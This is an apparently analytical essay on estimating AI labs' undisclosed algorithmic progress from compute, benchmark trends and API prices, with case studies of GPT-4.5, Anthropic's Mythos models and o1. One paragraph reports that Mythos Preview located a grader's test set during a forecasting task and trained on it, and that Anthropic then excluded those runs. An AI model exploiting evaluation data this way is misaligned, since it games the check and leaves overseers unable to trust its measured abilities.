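GPT-4.5 shows how much can depend on a single entry. Its score of 84.6%, against 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of this to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between OpenAI and Meta. Together these exceed the gain, so the terms for the individual models contribute −1.3. Llama 2 70B did better than the regression predicts, and GPT-4.5 did about 0.5 worse. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4.5 turned compute into performance only a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI's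 other models.

All of this assumes that OpenAI used 4 × 10^27 (10^27.6) FLOP to train GPT-4.5. If the true figure is ten times lower, log10(c) falls by one and the compute term falls by 0.789. The score hasn't changed, so the model's own term has to rise by the same amount, from about −0.5 to about +0.3. GPT-4.5 would then go from a quarter as efficient as its siblings to two and a half times as efficient.

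There are good reasons to think the true figure is at least that much lower. For a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At that utilisation, 100,000 H100s would have taken more than three years to reach 4 × 10^27. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that even a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of the figure in the regression.

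The table shows what follows from four possible values, with the slope and OpenAI's average held fixed.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Basis for the figure | Part of the 2.5 gain due to compute | GPT-4.5's own effect | Efficiency relative to OpenAI's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Guessed parameters and tokens | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.25x |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Tenfold reduction, for illustration | 2.1 | +0.3 | 2.5x |
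| 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips and days, middle of the range | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.8x |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores | 1.5 | +0.9 | 16x |

The last value comes from Epoch AI's list of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI apparently estimated it from the model's benchmark scores, so comparing it with those scores is circular, even though it looks like the value that most favours a secret advantage. When Epoch AI checked the method, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24.

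Even with the hardware-based figure, compute accounts for about 80% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The broad finding therefore still holds, but this correction removes the support for claiming that compute explains all of the improvement and that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient.

### The rerun without guessed figures

When Mertens and colleagues left out the models with compute figures from LifeArchitect.ai, the slope hardly changed, since hundreds of smaller open models determine it. Compute was again the largest contributor at the frontier. This is a fair reply to concerns about the slope, but it is much weaker support for the frontier result, because the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, also has a compute figure that looks wrong.

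The rerun gives DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 FLOP of training compute, while DeepSeek's own disclosures give 3.3 × 10^24, or about 10^24.5. The rerun's figure is nearly twenty times too high, and is what the formula yields with all of the model's roughly 670 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3's score is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's. With the corrected figure, compute contributes about 0.5 of that improvement instead of 1.5, so its share falls from about 80% to under 30%.

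The published breakdown is also inconsistent, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the stated total is 2.5. DeepSeek is one developer with an unusually sparse design, so we can draw only limited conclusions about the closed labs from it. But the rerun can't show that compute dominates at the frontier when its main example, correctly entered, is evidence against that. If Mertens and colleagues treated DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models the same way, that would also help explain why a company known for efficiency came last among the ten.

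Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when they add the ten reasoning models they had excluded, including o1. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, and the models with the most compute often weren't the best. A dataset that excludes reasoning models and uses GPT-4.5 as its endpoint will therefore give compute a bigger role.

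### One scale for many benchmarks

A single test also has a practical limit. Once the best models approach a perfect score, it can't tell them apart, and weak models all look equally bad on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. Its basic equation is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

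The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the fit sets both using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new scores arrive, uses the same method with different units.

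This fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the capability scores don't depend on an assumed relationship between compute and performance. That is an advantage for studying efficiency. However, a single score per model loses some information. For example, Claude models score higher on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and lower on one for identifying where photographs were taken.

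Developers could also inflate their models' scores on the scale by preparing for particular tests. The Rosetta Stone paper compared recent benchmarks that major labs cite in their own publications with others they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison would miss a lab that prepared for the general style of all such tests.

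### From capability to yearly efficiency gains

The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). As in the MIT regression, dividing by a slope converts a gain in performance into a gain in compute.

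The Rosetta Stone paper instead estimates the slope, k, within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, so that improving methods can't affect it. Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The paper's central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

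The range is 1x to 50x. Almost all of the disagreement comes from k, which is 0.18 for the first LLaMA family (a gain of 5x a year), 0.20 for Llama 2 (4x) and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 (20x). The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but has found no good reason to discard it. A separate calculation uses the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they are the most capable, and gives 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

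The appendix reports several other estimates. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on the frontier used. These figures are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20x. All of these calculations assume that better methods help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer gives reason to doubt this.

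The equation can also be applied to single models, including two from February 2025. GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4. With k at 0.168, GPT-4's methods would have needed exp(0.49/0.168), or about 18 times, GPT-4's compute to get there. Epoch AI estimates from GPT-4's chips and training time that it used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so matching GPT-4.5 would have taken about 3.9 × 10^26. If OpenAI actually used 2.7 × 10^26, its methods had become 1.4 times as efficient in two years, but if the LifeArchitect.ai figure is right, they had become a tenth as efficient.

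Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 in reasoning mode. By the same calculation, GPT-4's methods would have needed 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach that score. Anthropic's comments suggest that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI infers 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The gain over GPT-4's methods is about 25x, with a range of 8x to 76x. The compute estimate here comes from cost, so the calculation isn't circular.

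Most of the 25x is probably shared progress, so the gap between 1.4x and 25x does not measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not, but OpenAI had introduced that technique itself with o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had published a recipe for it by early 2025. Calculating the undisclosed part would require a rival's reasoning model with equally good cost information.

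Changing F tenfold changes b by 0.39 units, which is 1.3 years of progress at the central rate. If a lab's compute is uncertain by a factor of ten, its methods could therefore be more than a year ahead or more than a year behind with the same score.

### Falling compute for a fixed score

A more direct approach, which doesn't require a slope, is to track how the least compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculated at the time as the average of ten tests.

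For each threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to log compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. An average using weights he chose by judgement is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. His own overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

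The slopes range from a yearly fall in required compute of about 2x at a threshold of 50 points to about 30,000x at 45 points. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed roughly a week later, having used less than a tenth of the compute on Epoch AI's figures. Required compute appeared to fall sharply because xAI had trained an unusually large model for its score and the next model was more efficient, not because algorithms improved tenfold that week.

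One critic argued that the whole result depended on two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are both widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that dropping what was effectively one model had still moved the average noticeably. The average's sensitivity to so few models is a good reason to prefer the median.

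The critic's broader point is more convincing. Catching up with Grok or Llama is easier than catching up with the most efficient labs, and a single average describes neither case. This matters for estimating hidden progress because Scher's data leaves out most of the efficient closed labs, for which good compute figures aren't available. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, as seems plausible, including it would make the fall in compute at that threshold less steep. The missing models could bias other thresholds in either direction.

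Scher's method also picks the lowest compute figure at each threshold, which makes it vulnerable to underestimates. One figure that is ten times too low can become the new minimum, while a figure that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model over the threshold. An early version of his analysis gave 200x a year, partly because the compute data for two models contained mistakes, which he then corrected.

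Comparing two Alibaba models avoids most of these problems because the company disclosed their parameter counts and training tokens. Qwen2.5-72B used about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10^23, an elevenfold reduction, or about 46x per year. However, some of the saving in training compute was offset by greater use of compute at inference. The newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one.

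### Why the rates differ

Put on a yearly basis, the main estimates are as follows.

| Source | What it follows | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Typical non-reasoning model at a given compute | 3.4x | 1.4x–11x across subsamples |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the most efficient methods | 9x | 3x–40x |
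| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Least compute for a fixed score | 16x (median), 60x (weighted) | 2x–200x (overall view) |

Part of the pattern follows from which models each estimate selects, which helps explain why the same data and equation give both 6x and 9x. A typical model improves more slowly than the record-holder, because the record-holder combines good methods with good luck, and the rising number of attempts makes an unusually lucky result more likely. The most capable models also tend to lag behind the most efficient ones, since a lab trying to set a record will use compute freely.

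The handling of reasoning models explains more of the difference between the estimates. The MIT estimate excludes them. The Rosetta Stone and MIRI estimates include them but count only training compute, so any gain from thinking for longer is counted as a gain from better methods. That is partly right, since somebody had to work out how to train a model to do this. But a company that buys the answers also has to pay for the longer thinking, as the two Qwen models show.

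Scher also includes distilled models, which the main Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out. He argues that followers will always learn from existing models, so excluding distilled models would understate how fast a capability spreads. That seems right for measuring how fast followers catch up, but not for judging a leading lab's methods.

The choice of tests matters too. Scher's index leans towards recent benchmarks, including tasks that require tool use. Few developers trained for such tasks in 2023, so older models score poorly on them for reasons largely unrelated to compute efficiency. The Rosetta Stone scale also includes older tests, so it should be less affected.

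Finally, short intervals exaggerate yearly rates. The Rosetta Stone appendix contains a direct calculation much like Scher's, with results from 2x to 400x and a median of about 10x. It illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. But this fivefold difference is a developer effect, because two companies with different methods and budgets released the models at nearly the same time. Anyone who fits a trend line to such data will count one lab's advantage over another as progress by the whole field.

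The choice of rate also changes how long a lab's lead appears to be. If a developer gets three times as much from its compute as its rivals, its lead is about eleven months at 3.4x a year, under five months at 16x, and just over three months at 60x.

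## Sudden jumps above the benchmark trend

Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing scores with training compute is hardest for the newest closed models, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute was used. Another approach needs only release dates and scores. If a developer's models have improved steadily for years and a new one scores well above that trend, the developer has probably changed how it builds or tests its models. The change could be a secret method, but a bigger training run could produce the same jump.

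### Two slopes and a breakpoint

The usual test fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that capability rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

Suppose a lab's models score 130, 136, 142 and 148 at six-month intervals, a rise of 12 points a year. Three months later the lab announces a model that scores 157, where the old line predicts 151. With the breakpoint at the model that scored 148, the later slope is 9 points in three months, or 36 a year, and the ratio is 3. With the breakpoint one model earlier, scores rise from 142 to 157 in nine months, or 20 points a year, and the ratio is only 1.7. (A proper fit would also use the 148 in between, which would lower the ratio a little more.)

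The new model is six points above the line in both cases. If a model lands J points above a line of slope s, and the breakpoint is t years earlier, then

slope ratio ≈ 1 + J / (s × t)

The ratio rises as the window gets shorter, so a lab can raise it just by announcing a model sooner after the last one. J/s is a steadier measure. Here it is 6/12, which puts the model half a year ahead of the trend.

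One model's score isn't enough to tell whether progress has become permanently faster. In the example, the next model, released six months later, should score about 175 if the new slope continues, but 163 if the jump happened once and the old rate resumed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a slope-ratio test on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scale draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted the trend only to its own models that had set a new company record, which leaves few data points.

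The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

Most of this disagreement comes from the length of the window. Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. By the formula above, a jump of that size gives a ratio of about 3.6 over the two months since Opus 4.6 and 2.2 over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5. In both cases the model is about five months ahead of the trend (5.8/13.6 of a year).

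The score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic refitted the scale in June, the model scored 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Even the bottom of that interval is roughly three points above the old line. However, the interval only reflects how the score varies when a random fifth of the benchmarks is dropped. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty, and that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

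Anthropic ran the test to see whether AI was speeding up its own research, which its safety policy treats as a danger sign. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details of the advance are "research-sensitive".

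Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but a model can't have sped up the work that produced it. Anthropic also estimates that this uplift less than doubles overall progress, partly because researchers still need compute to test ideas at scale. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be overstated when examined. In some cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

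Labs rarely state outright that they have an undisclosed advance, and there is little reason to doubt that this one exists. But it is unclear how much of the jump it explains. Anthropic was asking whether people or AI systems deserved the credit, not whether the gain came from a better method or more compute. If its researchers worked out how to train a much larger model successfully, "human research" would accurately describe a jump that came mostly from scale.

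Outsiders could check some of this. Anyone can apply the AECI method, which is public, to public scores. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both tested Mythos Preview before its announcement. In another external test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. These results support the claim that the model was much better, but they don't show why.

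Nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce the AECI scores, since most of the benchmarks are private and only a few tests and models link them to the public ones. The public could not examine the advance either. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about it, but the card's account of external testing includes no conclusion from them about what caused the jump.

The main rival explanation is the model's size. The card describes the training data in general terms and gives no parameter count or compute figure, but information leaked before the announcement placed the model in a new tier, larger than Opus.

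The Rosetta Stone scale gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute would explain the jump. The best capability on that scale has risen by about half a unit a year, so five months of progress is about 0.21 units. With the usual slope of 0.168, unchanged methods would need exp(0.21/0.168), or about 3.5 times, the compute expected from the trend. The slopes for individual Llama families give a range of about three to six times. A new tier of model could plausibly have used that much more compute, so the jump doesn't require a new method. A secret method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5x would also explain it, with no extra compute.

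Price doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview to the general public, and a price for selected partners may not reflect the cost of running the model. The next Opus model had an ordinary list price, which *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* gives as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as for Opus 4.6.

### The models that followed

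Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic's chart showed the new model ahead of its public rivals but behind Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anyone who tracked only publicly available models would have seen no jump in April.

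Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in late May, compares the three models on a small set of 11 evaluations. Opus 4.7 scores 154.1, Opus 4.8 scores 155.5 and Mythos Preview scores 158.3. If Anthropic had found a method that improved any model, its next two releases might have been expected to benefit. The Opus results fit three explanations. The two Opus models may have been too far along in training, the method may only help much larger models, or Mythos Preview may simply have been bigger.

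The later Mythos models provide better evidence of whether progress had accelerated. Anthropic refits the whole scale for each report, so the table shows which fit each score comes from.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Fit | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | June | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Mythos 5 | June | September | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
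| Opus 5 | July | September | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

In the June fit, Mythos 5 is 2.4 points above Mythos Preview, which was announced nine weeks earlier. That is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. The steepest slope from April would have predicted a gain of nearly 12 points, which is far outside the interval, but the shallowest would have predicted 5, which isn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 concludes that the new model continues the old trend from a higher starting point. METR also found its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability and it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

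By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 was describing the Mythos Preview jump as "a one-time event". The evidence for this is decent, though the differences between the models are smaller than their error bars. Refitting can also mislead, since the scores Anthropic first published show an improvement of 0.7 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, while the September fit shows 2.5 points.

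A new size of model would probably produce a single upward shift, but so would one good discovery. The best clue is Opus 5, which had reached the Mythos level by July. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models, but if it kept Opus at the old size, size alone can't explain the higher line, though distillation from a Mythos model could.

We know about this case only because Anthropic chose to publish results for a model it wasn't releasing. The public could first use a Mythos-class model in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 with extra safeguards under the name Fable 5. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as good as the one announced, plotting it at the earlier date would put it another 1.6 points above the line. But older models would also move if plotted by their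 internal dates, so using an internal date only for Mythos Preview would exaggerate the jump. Anthropic also mentions two other models that it has no plans to release, known only as Model 1 and Model 2.

### Other causes of a jump

Based on the chip-based compute estimate, most of GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 seems to come from a larger training run. On a chart of scores against dates, the same improvement could be mistaken for a large algorithmic advance.

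Using more compute to answer questions can raise a model's score without further training. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, with one attempt each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000. The AECI trend uses each model's best-scoring setting, so a new setting that lets a model think for longer can raise the trend by itself.

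A developer can also train for a particular test. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It reached second place, while the publicly released version later ranked 32nd. The evidence is often less clear. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks.

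Sometimes a model gains access to the test items. In one of Anthropic's forecasting tasks, Mythos Preview found the test set that the grader used and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic noticed and excluded the affected runs. An outsider who saw only a final score could not have detected this. Leaks into the original training data are even harder to detect, because they leave no record of the model's actions.

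The harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages its tools and memory, can affect a benchmark score as much as a new generation of model. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like one. Adding the higher score to a chart of standard results would make a 37-point gain from the harness look like progress in the model. The higher score is still a real result, though, and may reflect a context-management method that a rival lacks.

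Anthropic's tests contain a similar example. On a task of speeding up low-level chip code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, a newer model, achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard harness, less than Opus 4.6 achieved with the better software.

The hardware used for a test can distort a trend. In June, Anthropic found that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had run on whatever processor was available. On a fixed processor, the result for Opus 4.7 rose from 34.8x to 50.7x, while that for Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces such errors, but longer thinking time or a better harness can raise most of the scores at once.

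### Whether progress sped up across the field

A jump that appears across several developers is less likely to come from one lab's harness or one large run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a jump in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code.

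A bent line will nearly always fit past data better than a straight one, even if the bend is only noise. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, measured how well each predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

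Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described them best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. The result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish a growth rate.

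WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. Still, this result suggests that the acceleration is partly confined to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train against them directly.

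This is much better evidence than one model above one company's trend line, but it still doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Outsiders know when this change happened and broadly what it involved, but not how much each part contributed to the gain.

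### From Q* to o1

The change to reasoning models also offers a chance to check what outsiders inferred about a secret method before they could see it. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. Reuters' source said that a model with vast computing resources could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, which made researchers optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims. A source told The Verge that the board had not received any such letter.

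Many people tried to work out the method from the name, which resembled both Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search algorithm. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed that OpenAI was searching through many possible lines of reasoning, scoring each step with a second model, and training on the results. Others took the reports as a sign that human-level AI was close.

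In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and aimed to use it to improve reasoning. That September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Performance improved with more of this training and when the model reasoned for longer. The link between Q* and o1 rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the early reports correctly described a new method that used a lot of compute and first showed its value in mathematics, about ten months before any public product.

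The more detailed guesses were less accurate. Lambert was right about reinforcement learning on reasoning, but OpenAI described a model that writes one long chain of thought, with no elaborate search. DeepSeek published its method for training a comparable model in January 2025 and reported that tree search and scoring individual steps had not worked well for it. This shows that a lab could get similar results without those techniques, though OpenAI may still have used them. The fear of an immediate threat to humanity also went well beyond the evidence, which was a model solving school mathematics.

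Benchmark trends would have given no warning of o1's jump. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, between the first Q* reports and o1, solved only 12% of the AIME problems. OpenAI's headline result for o1 in September was 74%, but the preview it released to the public that month solved about 45% with one attempt at each problem. The stronger version didn't come out until December.

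## The long decline in API prices

Developers that keep their methods secret still have to publish their prices. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged at three input tokens to one output token. By December 2024, on Epoch AI's figures, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at 12 cents per million tokens. This 300-fold fall in 21 months suggests large improvements in method, but cheaper chips, thinner margins and the choice of test can all contribute.

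### The parts of a price

The price of a token is the product of three terms, and the price of a task adds a fourth:

price per token = compute per token × cost per unit of compute × markup

price per task = price per token × tokens used

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^17 FLOP for a million tokens. Chips that generate text spend much of their time reading from memory, so this estimate assumes they average 10% of their top speed. At that rate, an H100 does 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, the million tokens cost about 70 cents to produce. A provider with a price three times its cost would charge about $2.10.

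Better algorithms can lower the compute per token, for example by getting the same capability from a smaller or sparser model. They can also raise or lower the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task. The cost per unit of compute depends partly on chip and electricity prices, which are unrelated to a lab's methods. It also depends on how fully the provider's software uses the chips. If engineers raise utilization from 10% to 20%, the cost per token halves without any change to the model. The markup depends on competition and the company's pricing goals.

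In the following invented case, the price of a token falls tenfold.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per million tokens | 3 units | 1 unit | 3x lower |
| Cost per unit of compute | $1.00 | $0.75 | 1.33x lower |
| Markup (price divided by cost) | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.5x lower |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10x lower |
| Tokens used per task | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2x higher |
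| Price per task | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 5x lower |

Only the threefold fall in compute per token could come from a better algorithm. The new model also writes twice as many tokens per task, so compute per task has fallen only 1.5-fold. An outsider can calculate from the two list prices that the three changes multiply to ten, but not how large each change is.

Even the threefold part need not come from a better training method. In 2024 the venture-capital firm a16z attributed falling prices partly to developers training models on far more tokens than researchers had once thought optimal. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text. Training compute doubles, and generating each token takes half as much compute. If the two models are equally capable, the price can fall by half even though the developer now gets less capability per FLOP of training,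 which means that G, as defined earlier, has fallen.

### From 9x to 900x a year

Epoch AI's best-known price trends use data up to early 2025. Its analysts took the same approach as Scher, but with prices in place of training compute. For various scores on six benchmarks, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the lowest price at which a model matched that score over time. Prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50x.

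The steepest trend is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is fitted to only four prices over seven months, from $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 12 cents for Phi 4 in December. The fitted price falls about 53-fold in that time, which would compound to nearly 900-fold over a full year, though no fall that large was observed. The trend for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, is among the slowest, with the price falling from $2.00 to 7 cents over 19 months.

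The choice of test can matter as much as the level of ability. In mid-December 2024, the cheapest model in the data that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost 12 cents, while the cheapest that matched it on MMLU cost $2.19, about 18 times as much. By the fitted lines, the price of matching GPT-4 had been falling by 40x a year on GPQA Diamond and about 16x a year on MMLU. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in most of the steep science and mathematics trends, but it doesn't appear at GPT-4's level on MMLU. A small model can do well at the kind of reasoning its makers trained it for and still lack general knowledge.

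Always choosing the cheapest model that meets a threshold will also tend to select some models that met it by luck. GPT-4's threshold on GPQA Diamond is only 33%, and guessing gets 25%. Epoch AI's standard error on such scores is around 3 percentage points, and one of the models in the trend, Claude 3 Haiku, qualified with exactly 33%.

The rate of decline also depends on the period measured. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50x to 200x a year, and prices fell faster even for scores that models had reached long before. Something changed across the market in 2024, but it needn't have been technical. Epoch AI says thinner profit margins may explain some of the falls, but it found no clear evidence of this and didn't try to model the causes.

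Its analysts left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens, which makes a low price per token misleading. They also checked six trends using the full cost of running the test. The two measures differed most at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400x a year and the cost of the test fell 200x. Comparing token prices was therefore a tolerable approximation for ordinary chatbots up to early 2025.

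### From a price fall to an algorithmic rate

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to break the price decline into its components. They recovered prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the Artificial Analysis website, and used the lowest price any provider offered for each model. Epoch AI's records gave them the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. They multiplied price by token count to get the cost of running each benchmark, so that a model with cheap tokens doesn't look cheap if it uses many of them. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has 21 prices for 19 models.

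Their regression is

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The score is again in log-odds. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score, so a value of −1.67 means the cost falls each year by a factor of exp(1.67), or 5.3. The main results use only models at the frontier of price and performance, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both. The cost fell 5.3x a year for GPQA Diamond and 11.7x for the mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified it fell 4.7x, with a 90% interval from 0.7x to 32x, which includes the possibility that the cost rose.

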